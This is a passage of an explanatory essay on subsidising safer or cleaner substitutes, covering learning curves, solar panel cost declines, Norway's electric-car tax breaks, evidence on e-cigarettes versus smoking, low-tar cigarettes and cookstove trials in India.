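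The optimistic result depends on a high elasticity of substitution (ε), which the paper assumes and does not estimate. Its argument is that renewable energy would be an excellent substitute for fossil energy if people could store and transport it efficiently. That condition is demanding for solar power, which produces nothing at night. Spending on batteries and power lines can therefore raise ε itself. Similarly, a non-agentic AI, which answers questions but does not act, might be a close substitute for an AI agent in medical diagnosis but a poor one in running a warehouse.

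The other doubtful assumption is that clean research succeeds as often as dirty research. Nobody can be sure that a design which exists only on paper will improve by 2 percent a year, however many scientists work on it.

The evidence is better for the basic claim that inventors follow incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of American air conditioners, which found that manufacturers mostly lowered purchase prices while energy was cheap and improved efficiency after oil prices jumped. They also cite David Popp's finding that energy prices affected the number of energy-saving patents between 1970 and 1994. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), describes the evidence for this response as ample. But these studies do not show that clean research continues after the support stops.

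### Learning curves and the price of catching up

A learning curve, also called an experience curve, turns the savings that come with experience into a simple rule, which is that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output is everything made so far, not one year's production. If the first *x*₁ units brought the cost to *c*₁, the cost after *x* units is

*c*₁ × (*x* / *x*₁)^(−*b*)

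and each doubling cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*). For a cut of 20 percent, *b* is about 0.32.

Suppose a petrol leaf blower costs 51.20 dollars and a battery one costs 100. The two work equally well, but the battery one spares the neighbours the fumes and noise. Factories have made a million battery blowers.

| Battery blowers made so far | Cost of the next one | Gap to the petrol blower |
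|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100.00 | $48.80 |
| 2 million | $80.00 | $28.80 |
| 4 million | $64.00 | $12.80 |
| 8 million | $51.20 | $0 |

A government that pays the cost difference between battery and petrol blowers on every battery blower from the first million to the eighth will spend about 98 million dollars, after which the battery blower needs no subsidy. The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If each doubling cuts the cost by only 10 percent, catching up takes 82 million blowers and about 680 million dollars. If the petrol blower becomes 20 percent cheaper in the meantime, the original total roughly doubles, to 205 million dollars.

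Learning also means that a switch can be worth subsidizing even when the competitiveness gap, *G*, is at first larger than the harm it prevents, *D*. Suppose each battery blower replaces a petrol one and spares the neighbours 20 dollars' worth of harm. The first subsidized sale costs 48.80 dollars, more than the harm it prevents. But the seven million subsidized sales together cost 98 million dollars and prevent 140 million dollars of harm, and every later sale prevents harm without a subsidy. Private companies have less reason to pay for those early losses, since competitors can copy what they learn.

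All this depends on production causing costs to fall. Costs might instead fall over time as scientists elsewhere make discoveries, with output growing because the product has become cheaper. If output grows at a steady rate, both explanations produce the same curve, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve which is right. If the second is right, the government could have waited for costs to fall without spending its 98 million dollars.

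### Why solar panels became cheap

Solar panels have one of the best-known learning curves. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, report that the cost of a panel has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s. In 2015 dollars, a panel cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. At 20 percent per doubling, the fall from 1980 to 2012 would take almost 15 doublings, or a nearly 28,000-fold increase in cumulative capacity.

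To look for causes behind the correlation, the researchers identified what had physically changed. They wrote the cost per watt as the cost of the silicon, the other materials and running the factory, divided by the power of the panels that pass inspection, and entered the values for each of the three years. Between 1980 and 2012, for example, the share of sunlight that a panel turned into electricity rose from 8 to 15.2 percent, and the silicon wafers inside became about a third as thick.

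Dividing the credit is tricky because the improvements multiply. If a factory uses half as much silicon and the price of silicon also halves, its silicon bill drops from 100 dollars to 25. Either change alone would have saved 50 dollars, but together they save 75. Kavlak and colleagues use a method that follows both changes as they happen together, and would credit each with 37.50 dollars.

| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
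|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% |

Each column totals about 100 percent when a small item for other changes in factory costs is included. Larger factories became the main cause after 2001, when a typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of panels a year.

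They then traced each change to the kind of activity behind it. They attributed 59 percent of the total fall in cost to public and private research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale, and 7 percent to learning from routine production. The name "learning curve" is therefore misleading for solar power, since workers' growing experience contributed fairly little compared with research and development and bigger plants.

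### How much of the fall policy caused

Governments supported solar power by paying for research and creating demand. In 2000, Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a high fixed price, called a feed-in tariff, for their electricity for 20 years. Other governments required power companies to buy a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources.

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such market-building policies account for about 60 percent of the fall in module costs from 1980 to 2012. This figure combines the contributions of economies of scale, routine learning and half of the research. They count half of the research because private companies funded about that share, and did so because they expected to sell panels. If private research achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies would still account for roughly a third of the fall.

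Crediting policy with the full 60 percent overstates its effect, because that share came from having a growing market, and policy created only part of that market. Some people would have bought panels without any subsidy, for satellites, remote telephone masts or cabins far from the grid, and those sales would have supported some research and some larger factories.

From 2001 to 2012, when the market grew fastest, the same method attributes about $2.25 of the $3.00 fall in module cost per watt to market growth. Without that growth, modules would have cost about $3.30 per watt in 2012 instead of $1.08. If policy was responsible for only half of the growth, modules would have cost about $2.20 per watt without policy, still twice the actual figure. This estimate is crude, because slower progress in one year would have affected the next, but the effect of policy would be small only if policy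 caused very little of the growth.

There is less evidence on how much individual countries contributed. Factories grew enormously while Germany was one of the largest buyers, which fits the view that its tariffs mattered. But companies sell panels worldwide, and a Chinese factory could expand to serve customers in Germany, Spain and Japan at once. Kavlak and colleagues study global costs and do not estimate each country's share of the credit. An equation for the cost of a panel also cannot account for luck, such as the right engineer starting a company at the right moment.

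Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that subsidies had mattered much compared with the general advance of technology. Some improvements did come from outside the solar industry, especially from the computer chip industry, which developed ways to grow and slice silicon crystals and sold its rejected wafers to panel makers. But in the same study, Kavlak and colleagues estimate that outside developments caused at most 23 percent of the fall. The rest came from people working on solar panels. The 60 percent figure also leaves out public research, which is deliberate effort too.

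He could still say that companies would eventually have made the technology competitive anyway. That may be true, and no cost equation can disprove it. But when a harm accumulates, getting that result 20 years earlier is most of the reason for a subsidy. He was right that supporters have to demonstrate the effect of policy rather than assume it, but judging by the evidence on solar power, the effect was probably large.

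Solar power is also a favourable example. Its costs fell faster than those of any other energy technology, and people discuss it today because it worked. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, a review of solar policy, describes a fall that confounded expectations. A government choosing what to support in 1980 could not have known that solar panels would follow a 20 percent curve through 15 doublings. Solar's history shows that deliberate support can close a very wide gap, but not how often support fails.

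### Electric cars in Norway

Norway made electric cars competitive mainly by changing prices for its own buyers. MojaNorwegia's *Norway One Step Away from Another Record* (2026) reports that only 473 of the 20,669 new cars registered there in November 2026 were not electric. The electric share of new cars was 98 percent for the first eleven months of the year, up from 64.5 percent in 2021. Because older cars take years to replace, electric cars made up only 36.1 percent of all cars on the road at the end of October, according to Il Messaggero's *Norvegia, immatricolazioni elettriche record al 98,8%, quota marchi cinesi al 22,5%* (2026).

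Norway's tax advantages for electric cars date from 1990, when it stopped charging import tax on them. It later exempted them from its 25 percent value-added tax (VAT). For a long time their owners also paid no road tolls, ferry charges or parking fees. The Corporate Leaders Group, a business network, notes that exemptions are powerful in Norway because its taxes are high. The government could therefore make electric cars much cheaper than other cars by not taxing them.

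By 2025 the VAT exemption alone was worth 17.5 billion kroner, according to the Norwegian government's *The National Budget 2026* (2025), or roughly 100,000 kroner (about 9,000 euros) for each electric car sold that year. Nearly all new cars were already electric, so the government concluded that it was now simply subsidizing car purchases and began to withdraw the exemption.

| Year | Part of the price free of VAT | VAT on a car priced at 400,000 kroner |
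|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First 500,000 kroner | 0 |
| 2026 | First 300,000 kroner | 25,000 |
| 2027 (proposed) | First 150,000 kroner | 62,500 |
| 2028 (planned) | None | 100,000 |

AutoReview's *Zelfs in hét EV-paradijs wordt een elektrische auto straks duizenden euro's duurder* (2026) describes these steps. Parliament was due to vote on the 2027 budget on 7 December 2026.

The first large cut, in January 2026, added up to 50,000 kroner to the tax on a car, but buyers did not return to petrol. Dagens PS's *Elbilarna som blir 37 500 kronor dyrare vid årsskiftet* (2026) reports that the motorists' organization NAF compared the prices of 26 models before and after the cut and found that 17 had gone up by the full amount of the extra tax. The electric share still rose from 95.2 percent in the first ten months of 2025 to 98 percent in the same months of 2026, and total sales grew by about 5 percent.

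Norway's reduction in support for electric cars may have done little to narrow the gap between them and fossil-fuel cars. Bloomberg's *Norway to Trim EV Support as Sales of Battery Models Hit 95%* (2025) reports that the government also proposed a higher purchase tax on fossil-fuel cars, so that the overall incentive to choose an electric one would remain. Norway may therefore not be an example of the economic model's temporary support, which the government can remove once the substitute is ahead.

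Buyers notice the tax. They registered 35,188 cars in December 2025, just before the change, and 2,218 the month after. But buying a car a few weeks early is a much smaller decision than choosing a different kind of engine, so we can't infer from the rush how many people would pick petrol if the taxes were equal.

Using research from Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, NAF estimates that charging full VAT on electric cars would leave 270,000 fewer of them on Norwegian roads, about a quarter of the current number. NAF represents motorists, who would pay the tax, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Some of the reduction would also come from people delaying a purchase rather than buying a petrol car. Even this estimate implies that most of the present fleet does not depend on the VAT exemption.

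The timing suggests that the cars' own appeal mattered a lot. The tax breaks existed for about 20 years before many people used them, because the electric cars of the 1990s and 2000s were mostly tiny and could not go far on a charge. Sales rose quickly only after large manufacturers began selling better ones in the 2010s. Charging also became easier, and by mid-2026 nearly 11,000 cars could fast-charge at the same time, according to the Norwegian EV Association's *Norwegian EV policy*.

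A comparison with other countries suggests that policy contributed to Norway's high share of electric cars. Manufacturers sell much the same electric cars across Europe and beyond, but only about one in four new cars worldwide was electric in 2025. Norwegians are richer than most and have cheap hydroelectric power, which explains some of the difference. These advantages are unlikely to explain all of it, given that an ordinary electric family car came with a tax advantage of 100,000 kroner.

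Norway did little to make electric cars better, since it has no large car industry and buys fewer than 200,000 new cars a year. Battery makers and carmakers elsewhere closed most of the gap in quality, and Norwegian taxes made up for the rest years before electric cars could have competed on price without them. If parliament keeps to the plan, electric cars will have no VAT advantage in 2028, but the purchase tax on fossil-fuel cars will still favour them.

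## Nicotine, the case with the most direct evidence

Norway's tax breaks were open to every buyer of an electric car, so nobody can be sure what those buyers would have bought without them. The evidence on nicotine is better because researchers have randomly assigned smokers to a safer product or to some other help, and neighbouring states and provinces have taxed or restricted that product at different times.

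Nicotine keeps people smoking, but most of the damage comes from the smoke of burning tobacco. Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* (2026) gives the World Health Organization's estimate that smoking causes more than seven million deaths a year, including 1.6 million among non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. A product that supplies nicotine without burning anything could prevent most of them. Three kinds have found large markets:

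- e-cigarettes, or vapes, which heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine into a vapour;
- heated tobacco, which warms tobacco enough to release nicotine without setting it alight;
- snus, a moist ground tobacco that people tuck under the upper lip.

Smokers make up about three-quarters of the people killed by smoking. *H*, the harm a buyer avoids by switching, is therefore very large, which makes tobacco a much easier test for the strategy than pollution. If a safer product can't attract people whose own lives are at risk, it has little chance where the harm falls on strangers.

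### Why smokers rejected Premier

R. J. Reynolds, the American company behind Camel and Winston, began selling such a product, called Premier, in 1988. It looked like a cigarette but had a carbon tip. When lit, the tip heated air that passed through a capsule of beads coated with tobacco extract, so very little tobacco burned. Reynolds tested Premier in St. Louis, Phoenix and Tucson and withdrew it within months, after reportedly spending more than $300 million.

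Smokers disliked almost everything about Premier. It tasted and smelled bad, particularly if they lit it with a match, and they had to suck hard to get anything out. Low-tar cigarettes, which had sold on a vaguer promise of safety, at least tasted like cigarettes. Reynolds also could not easily advertise Premier as safer, because health groups were already asking the US drug regulator to treat it as a drug.

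Nicotine is only part of what makes smoking satisfying. Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* that smokers who receive nicotine directly into a vein do not find it as satisfying as a cigarette, and that smokers whose throats have been numbed enjoy smoking less. People also miss having something to hold and the company of other smokers. Patches and gum offer none of this and deliver nicotine slowly. E-cigarettes imitate much more of the experience, including the puff and the visible cloud.

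### What happened when smokers were given e-cigarettes

In *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj (2019) recruited 886 adults through free stop-smoking services in England. They offered one group a choice of patches, gum, sprays and similar products for up to three months, and encouraged people to combine them. They gave the other group a refillable e-cigarette and one bottle of liquid, and people then had to buy their own. Both groups had weekly counselling for at least four weeks.

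To count as abstinent, a participant had to report smoking no more than five cigarettes from two weeks after the quit date until the end of the year, and then pass a breath test for carbon monoxide. The researchers counted anyone they lost touch with as a smoker.

| After one year | E-cigarette group | Nicotine-replacement group |
|---|---|---|
| Abstinent from smoking | 18.0% | 9.9% |
| Still using the assigned product, among the abstinent | 80% | 9% |
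| Still using the assigned product, among everyone | 39.5% | 4.3% |

For every 12 people who got an e-cigarette instead of nicotine replacement, one more stopped smoking. Most quitters in the e-cigarette group had switched to another source of nicotine, while most in the other group had given up nicotine too. This is the expected result for a safer substitute, though doctors may see it as a weakness of e-cigarettes.

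The e-cigarette may have done better because participants rated it more satisfying than nicotine replacement. In the e-cigarette group, 53 percent used theirs every day for the first four weeks, against 10 percent of the nicotine-replacement group. A starter pack also cost only £19.40 wholesale, while three months of a single nicotine-replacement product cost the health service about £120. But participants still found the e-cigarette less satisfying than a cigarette, and more than four in five of those given one did not manage a year without smoking, even though they had come for help to quit.

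The researchers could not hide from participants which product they had. Three-quarters had used nicotine replacement before and were smoking again, so some of those assigned to it may have expected little from it and tried less hard to quit. Hajek and colleagues tried to limit this by recruiting only people with no strong preference for either product, but low expectations could still account for part of the difference. Stanton Glantz, a prominent critic of e-cigarettes, accepted that the trial was well done. In *RCT comparing e-cigs to NRT shows effectiveness* (2019), he stressed that it took place within a supervised programme with counselling, which most people who buy a vape in a shop don't get.

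A larger trial in Switzerland later enrolled 1,246 smokers who wanted to set a quit date. All of them had counselling. One group also got free e-cigarettes and liquid, while the other got a voucher to spend on nicotine replacement or anything else. After six months, 28.9 percent of the e-cigarette group had stayed off cigarettes throughout, compared with 16.3 percent of the voucher group. But only 20.1 percent of the e-cigarette group were free of nicotine in any form, compared with 33.7 percent of the voucher group.

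Some results are less favourable. In the Canadian E3 trial, smokers used e-cigarettes for only 12 weeks. A year after the start, 23.6 percent of the nicotine e-cigarette group had not smoked in the past week, compared with 19.7 percent of those given e-cigarettes without nicotine and 9.9 percent of those who had counselling alone, according to *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*. The small difference between the two e-cigarette groups fits the idea that the puffing itself matters. But fewer than 4 percent of any group had abstained continuously. In the Finnish trial *Electronic Cigarettes vs Varenicline for Smoking Cessation in Adults*, e-cigarettes beat a placebo by about 21 percentage points, while varenicline, a tablet that reduces the craving for nicotine, beat it by about 24.

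### The combined evidence from trials

Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials, regularly updates a review of e-cigarettes. It also rates how confident readers should be in each result. Lindson and colleagues gave these estimates of how many people in 100 would stop smoking for at least six months:

| Compared with | Quitters with the alternative | Quitters with nicotine e-cigarettes | Certainty |
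|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement | 6 | 9 | High |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 6 | 8 | Moderate |
| Counselling only or no support | 4 | 7 | Low |

The last rating is low mainly because participants knew whether they had been given anything, and those without an e-cigarette often also had less support. The August 2026 update covers 80 trials and 29,861 people. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* reports a similar pattern, with 8 to 10 of every 100 people quitting on nicotine e-cigarettes, compared with 6 on nicotine replacement.

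Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, said in *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) that the pooled trials used varied treatments, so they do not prove that vaping works better than the best combination of a patch and a faster-acting nicotine product with counselling. The English trial partly addresses this objection, since 88 percent of its nicotine-replacement group used combinations, but it is only one trial.

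The trials therefore show fairly conclusively that a more appealing substitute gets more people to switch. The effect is modest, at three or four extra quitters per 100 attempts. Across a whole population it could be larger, because smokers can try vaping many times and some who never meant to quit may drift into it, or smaller, because others would have quit anyway. The trials also don't cover people who take up vaping without ever having smoked.

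### Taxes on e-cigarettes

A state tax on e-cigarettes makes them less competitive with cigarettes without otherwise changing them. *The Effects of E-Cigarette Taxes on E-Cigarette Prices and Tobacco Product Sales* (Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2022) examines these taxes using shop-scanner records from 2013 to 2019. Shops passed 90 percent of the tax on to customers. A 10 percent rise in e-cigarette prices cut e-cigarette sales by about 22 percent, while the same rise in cigarette prices cut cigarette sales by only about 4 percent. When either product became more expensive, people bought more of the other.

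These numbers are a problem for proposals to tax both products alike, because vapers respond to price much more than smokers do. A tax that barely reduces smoking can drive many people away from vaping, which is safer. Britain planned its first duty on vaping liquid for October 2026, along with an increase in tobacco duty to keep some of the difference in price.

Estimates of how many extra cigarettes people smoke because of an e-cigarette tax are much less certain. *Analysis of state portrayals of the risks of e-cigarette use* cites an estimate by Cotti and colleagues that a national e-cigarette tax in line with the one on cigarettes would lead people to buy 5.5 more packs of cigarettes for each e-cigarette pod they gave up. A pod is a small cartridge of liquid, and few people seem likely to replace one with 5.5 packs, which is 110 cigarettes.

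The same article describes a study of Minnesota, which taxes e-cigarettes heavily. The study estimated that a 10 percent rise in e-cigarette prices increased cigarette consumption by 13 percent, and that 32,400 more adults would have quit smoking without the tax. But Minnesota sharply raised its cigarette tax in 2013, the same year it increased its e-cigarette tax, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the direction of the results is more believable than their size.

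### Bans on flavours

Many American states and cities have restricted the fruit, sweet and mint flavours that make vaping attractive, chiefly to protect teenagers. In *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026) used retail sales data from January 2018 to March 2023 to compare the change in sales where a restriction took effect with the change over the same period where none did (difference-in-differences). Shops sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes for every 0.7-millilitre e-cigarette pod they did not sell because of the restrictions. The increase included cigarette brands that underage smokers particularly like.

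Juul, the company that made pods of this size popular, described one as roughly equal to a pack of 20 cigarettes. On that basis, smoking replaced more than half of the lost vaping, a displacement coefficient of about 0.55 to 0.75. Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026), in *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, cite a survey in which the average expert thought that vaping takes away 37 percent as much healthy life as smoking does. At that rate, giving up one pod saves as much health as giving up 7.4 cigarettes, but people smoked 11 to 15 more cigarettes for each pod they gave up. The restrictions would do more good than harm only if vaping were at least 55 to 75 percent as harmful as smoking. This is a rough calculation, since harm may not be proportional to nicotine, and it leaves out any later benefit to teenagers who never become addicted.

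Surveys of users point the same way as the sales figures, with clear differences by age:

| Study | People | Change in vaping | Change in smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotti and colleagues (2024) | School students | Frequent or daily use down 1.2 to 2.5 points | Some evidence of an increase |
| Cotti and colleagues (2024) | Aged 18 to 20 | Similar fall | Clearer evidence of an increase |
| Friedman and colleagues (2024) | Aged 18 to 29 | Daily use down 3.6 points | Daily use up 2.2 points |

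The first two rows come from *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* (Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2024), which found no effect on vaping among adults aged 21 and over. The last row comes from *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024), a study of 376,963 people. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* (2026) reports the changes in the last row relative to 2018 rates, with daily vaping down 80 percent and daily smoking up 22 percent.

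Smoking was falling almost everywhere in these years, so "rose" here means that it fell less in states with flavour restrictions than the comparison states would lead one to expect. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (2025) also found more smoking than expected among young people, but the difference among youths had disappeared by 2023. The paper raises the possibility of a floor effect. If hardly any teenagers in a state still smoke, the rate has little room to fall further, and the state will seem to do badly compared with states that started with higher rates.

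### Disputes over the method

An early and widely quoted study by Abigail Friedman found that smoking among high-school students in San Francisco rose relative to other districts after the city banned flavoured tobacco products, including vapes. According to Massachusetts General Hospital, Jonathan Winickoff and his colleagues objected that the survey took place before the city began to enforce the ban, which made the study a before-and-after comparison "without any 'after' data". In December 2018 only 17 percent of shops were complying. In neighbouring Oakland, where the survey took place after a restriction on convenience stores, youth vaping fell from 11.2 to 8.0 percent and smoking also fell.

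The objection seriously weakens the San Francisco result. But Oakland is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because teenage smoking was also falling in places with no restriction. The later studies are harder to dismiss because they cover many states and several years.

Davis and colleagues tested the effect of restricting vape flavours in Canada, where tobacco laws are stricter and include a national ban on menthol cigarettes. They compared provinces that restricted flavours with those that did not, and estimated that the restrictions raised cigarette sales by 9.6 percent. Petrol stations and convenience stores almost stopped selling flavoured vapes, but their sales of tobacco-flavoured and unflavoured ones more than doubled, so many customers evidently kept vaping.

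Nine large provinces are a small sample, and the first restrictions began in April 2020, just as the pandemic was changing where people shopped. The cigarette figures record shipments to wholesalers and shops, which vary widely from month to month. Petrol stations and convenience stores account for only 31 percent of Canadian vape sales, so data from them miss people who moved to specialist vape shops or the internet. The 9.6 percent figure is best read as a sign that the American pattern also occurs outside the United States.

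Davis and colleagues report that 15 of 21 studies in Begh, Conde and colleagues' review, *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (2025), gave evidence that making e-cigarettes harder to get increases youth smoking. This count somewhat overstates the agreement, because many of the American studies examine the same state laws, and the economist Michael Pesko co-wrote the review, both sales studies, the tax study and the survey of 18- to 29-year-olds. There is also contrary evidence from Canada, where vaping fell when provinces banned menthol cigarettes, as one would expect if people used the two products together.

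Still, the tax and flavour studies examine different laws with different data, and most find that people smoke more when vaping becomes more expensive or less pleasant. This is good evidence that e-cigarettes replace some cigarettes, at least among young adults. For older smokers, who are closest to developing the diseases that smoking causes, the flavour studies mostly find no clear effect in either direction.

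### Sweden, Japan and Britain

National records cover a longer period but leave more room for other explanations. Swedish men began switching from cigarettes to snus around the 1970s. The European Union banned the sale of snus in 1992, but Sweden obtained an exemption when it joined in 1995. Eurostat found that 6.4 percent of Swedes smoked daily in 2019, compared with 18.4 percent of people across the EU. Swedish men have also long had some of the lowest lung cancer death rates in Europe.

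Snus plausibly explains the men's early lead. But Swedish women also gave up smoking in large numbers, and few of them used snus until recently. Taxes, smoke-free restaurants and changing habits must therefore explain a good part of Sweden's low smoking rate. Comparing men with women is imperfect, though, because a man who switches to snus may make it easier for his wife to stop smoking.

Japan changed much faster. Philip Morris began testing IQOS, a heated tobacco device, in the city of Nagoya in 2014 and sold it nationwide from 2016. Japan effectively bans the sale of e-cigarettes with nicotine, so heated tobacco had little competition from them. Cigarette sales fell from about 183 billion in the 2015 financial year to about 99 billion in 2020.

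Cigarette sales in Japan had been falling since the 1990s, but they fell far faster after the heated tobacco product IQOS arrived. Tax increases from October 2018 contributed to the later part of this faster decline but can't explain the earlier part. IQOS reached different regions at different times, and economists at the American Cancer Society found that cigarette sales in each region turned down when it arrived there. This timing makes Japan the strongest national case. The health benefit is less clear, because many people who use heated tobacco still smoke, and most kept using tobacco in some form.

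In the United Kingdom, smoking fell from about 20 percent of adults in 2011 to 10.6 percent in 2024. That year, official statisticians counted 5.4 million vapers and 4.9 million cigarette smokers in Great Britain, the first time vapers outnumbered smokers. Whether smoking fell faster once vaping caught on depends on the measure. About 45 percent of British adults smoked in 1974, and the rate fell by roughly 0.7 percentage points a year both before and after 2011. As a proportion of the remaining smokers, however, the fall sped up from about 2 percent a year to 5 percent.

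The second measure is probably fairer, since the remaining smokers tend to be more addicted, but it does not isolate the effect of vaping. Over the same years, Britain also raised tobacco taxes, banned shops from displaying cigarettes and required plain packaging. Given the trial results, e-cigarettes probably caused some of the extra decline, but the national totals cannot show how much.

### People who both vape and smoke

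A smoker who adds vaping to an unchanged number of cigarettes gains nothing. In the English trial, 173 people in the e-cigarette group were still vaping after a year, but only 63 of them had stayed off cigarettes. Some of the other 110 had probably quit smoking after a slip or missed the breath test, but many must have been both vaping and smoking. Among British vapers in 2024, about four in ten also smoked.

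Some of these people smoke less than they did before. Among people in the trial who had not quit, 12.8 percent of the e-cigarette group cut their smoking by at least half, supported by a breath test, compared with 7.4 percent of the nicotine-replacement group. Cutting down probably helps less than one might hope, because even a few cigarettes a day do considerable damage to the heart. Using both cigarettes and e-cigarettes may be a step toward quitting or a way to put it off, and a survey at a single point in time can't show which.

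### Young people who never smoked

In 2019 more than a quarter of American high-school students had vaped in the past month. Many had never smoked, so for them vaping was an added risk. Teenagers who vape are also more likely to smoke later, which leads some researchers to call vaping a gateway to cigarettes. *Increased e-cigarette use prevalence is associated with decreased smoking prevalence* proposes instead that friends, family and a taste for risk draw the same teenagers to both products. The link between vaping and later smoking weakens when researchers adjust for such factors.

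Teenage smoking in the United States also kept falling during the vaping boom, from about 16 percent of high-school students in 2011 to about 2 percent in 2024. This decline is hard to reconcile with a large gateway effect, although it could hide a small one. Vaping among high-school students had also dropped to about 8 percent by 2024.

A simple sum shows what the argument over young people depends on. Let *h* be the harm of vaping as a fraction of the harm of smoking. Each smoker who switches completely avoids 1 − *h*, and each new vaper who would otherwise have used nothing suffers *h*. The gains then outweigh the losses as long as the number of new vapers for each smoker who switches is below

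(1 − *h*) / *h*

With the experts' average of 37 percent, the limit is 1.7 new vapers per switcher. Public Health England, a former government agency, put the harm of vaping at around 5 percent of smoking's, which would raise the limit to 19. People who agree on every sales figure and survey can therefore still disagree about whether e-cigarettes have been good for public health. The formula also treats a year of harm to a teenager as equal to a year of harm to a long-time smoker, which not everyone would accept.

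### Long-term harm and what people believe about it

No one can yet narrow down *h* by observation, because e-cigarettes have been widely used for less than 20 years and lung cancer often takes longer than that to develop. Cochrane's reviewers found no evidence of increased serious harm in the trials, but most lasted a year or less. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the senior author, says there is very strong evidence that regulated e-cigarettes are substantially less harmful than smoking, because users take in much less of the chemicals that cause disease. Illegal vapes can contain other substances or have unstable batteries. The uncertainty matters because long use is common. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) reports that 54 percent of people who use e-cigarettes to quit are still using them six months later.

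The Pharmaceutical Journal reports a survey by the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, published in July 2026, in which 54 percent of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking. The evidence does not support that belief. A smoker who holds it puts *H* at zero or below, as some drivers did with Ford's seat belts, and will switch only if vaping is cheaper or more enjoyable.

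Part of the confusion in the United States dates from 2019, when an outbreak of severe lung injuries put thousands of vapers in hospital. Investigators traced most cases to an additive in illegal cannabis vapes, but many warnings referred to e-cigarettes in general. *Analysis of state portrayals of the risks of e-cigarette use* cites its authors' earlier finding that cigarette sales rose immediately after the outbreak, and suggests that the warnings may have led some vapers to go back to smoking.

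## When the safer product does not reduce harm

Smokers had switched to a supposedly safer product once before. Tobacco companies began promoting "light" and low-tar cigarettes heavily in the 1970s, and by the 1990s most American smokers used them. These cigarettes replaced stronger ones almost one for one but seem to have saved few lives, if any. A substitute can fail like this because people use it differently from how researchers tested it. In other cases, some users move to something worse, or people feel safer and take more risks.

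### Low-tar cigarettes

The tar figure for an American cigarette came from a smoking machine. Under the method that the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1967, the machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Companies lowered the reading partly by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The average machine reading fell from about 38 milligrams of tar per cigarette in the mid-1950s to about 12 by the late 1990s.

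Thinner smoke also contains less nicotine, so smokers of low-tar cigarettes drew harder and puffed more often. Many covered the filter's ventilation holes with their lips or fingers without noticing. Even with the holes open, someone who takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds draws about three times as much smoke per minute as the testing machine.

In a 2004 study of more than 900,000 American adults, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues found that smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar cigarettes were about as likely to die of lung cancer as smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes. Only smokers of strong, unfiltered cigarettes had a clearly higher risk. Low-tar cigarettes may have done harm overall, because some smokers chose them instead of quitting. American law has banned labels such as "light" and "mild" since 2010.

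Part of the evidence on vaping avoids this mistake, because researchers measure the chemicals in users' bodies as well as those in the vapour.

### Cookstoves in India

About a third of the world's people rely on solid fuels such as wood, dung and coal, and the smoke from their cooking fires causes lung and heart disease. Charities and governments have handed out many millions of stoves that burn more cleanly in the laboratory. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) tested one of these stoves in the Indian state of Orissa, where the charity Gram Vikas was already planning to distribute it. The stove was mostly mud, with an enclosed flame and a chimney. It cost about $12.50, of which the household paid 75 cents.

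The study covered 2,575 households in 44 villages. A public lottery in each village gave a third of the households stoves at the start and another third about two years later, while the rest waited until the end. The researchers followed the households for four years and measured carbon monoxide in people's breath, which shows how much smoke they had recently inhaled.

| Time since the stoves arrived | Extra meals a week on a clean stove in good condition | Carbon monoxide in the main cook's breath |
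|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.5 | 7.5% lower |
| Year 2 | 3.6 | 2% lower |
| Year 3 | 1.8 | 1% higher |
| Year 4 | 4.0 | 1% higher |

Households cooked about 14 meals a week, so even in the best year they still cooked most meals on the old stove. The new stoves cracked and their chimneys clogged. Usage recovered in the fourth year because Gram Vikas repaired and rebuilt many of the stoves. Only about 60 percent of owners whose stove was in good condition said they cleaned and used it properly.

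Hanna and colleagues found no improvement in lung function, birth weight, infant deaths or any other health measure they examined. Families burned as much wood as before and spent more time on repairs.

The stoves' effect on smoke was small throughout. It is less certain that they reduced smoke at first and then stopped working, because the first-year fall is only marginally significant and the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall of the same size. Households choose whether to use the stove at every meal, so a subsidy that makes it competitive on the day of purchase may do little for daily use.

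In an earlier trial in Guatemala with closer supervision, fieldworkers inspected the stoves every week and arranged repairs. Women's exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60 percent. But those stoves cost $100 to $150, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the inspections alone.

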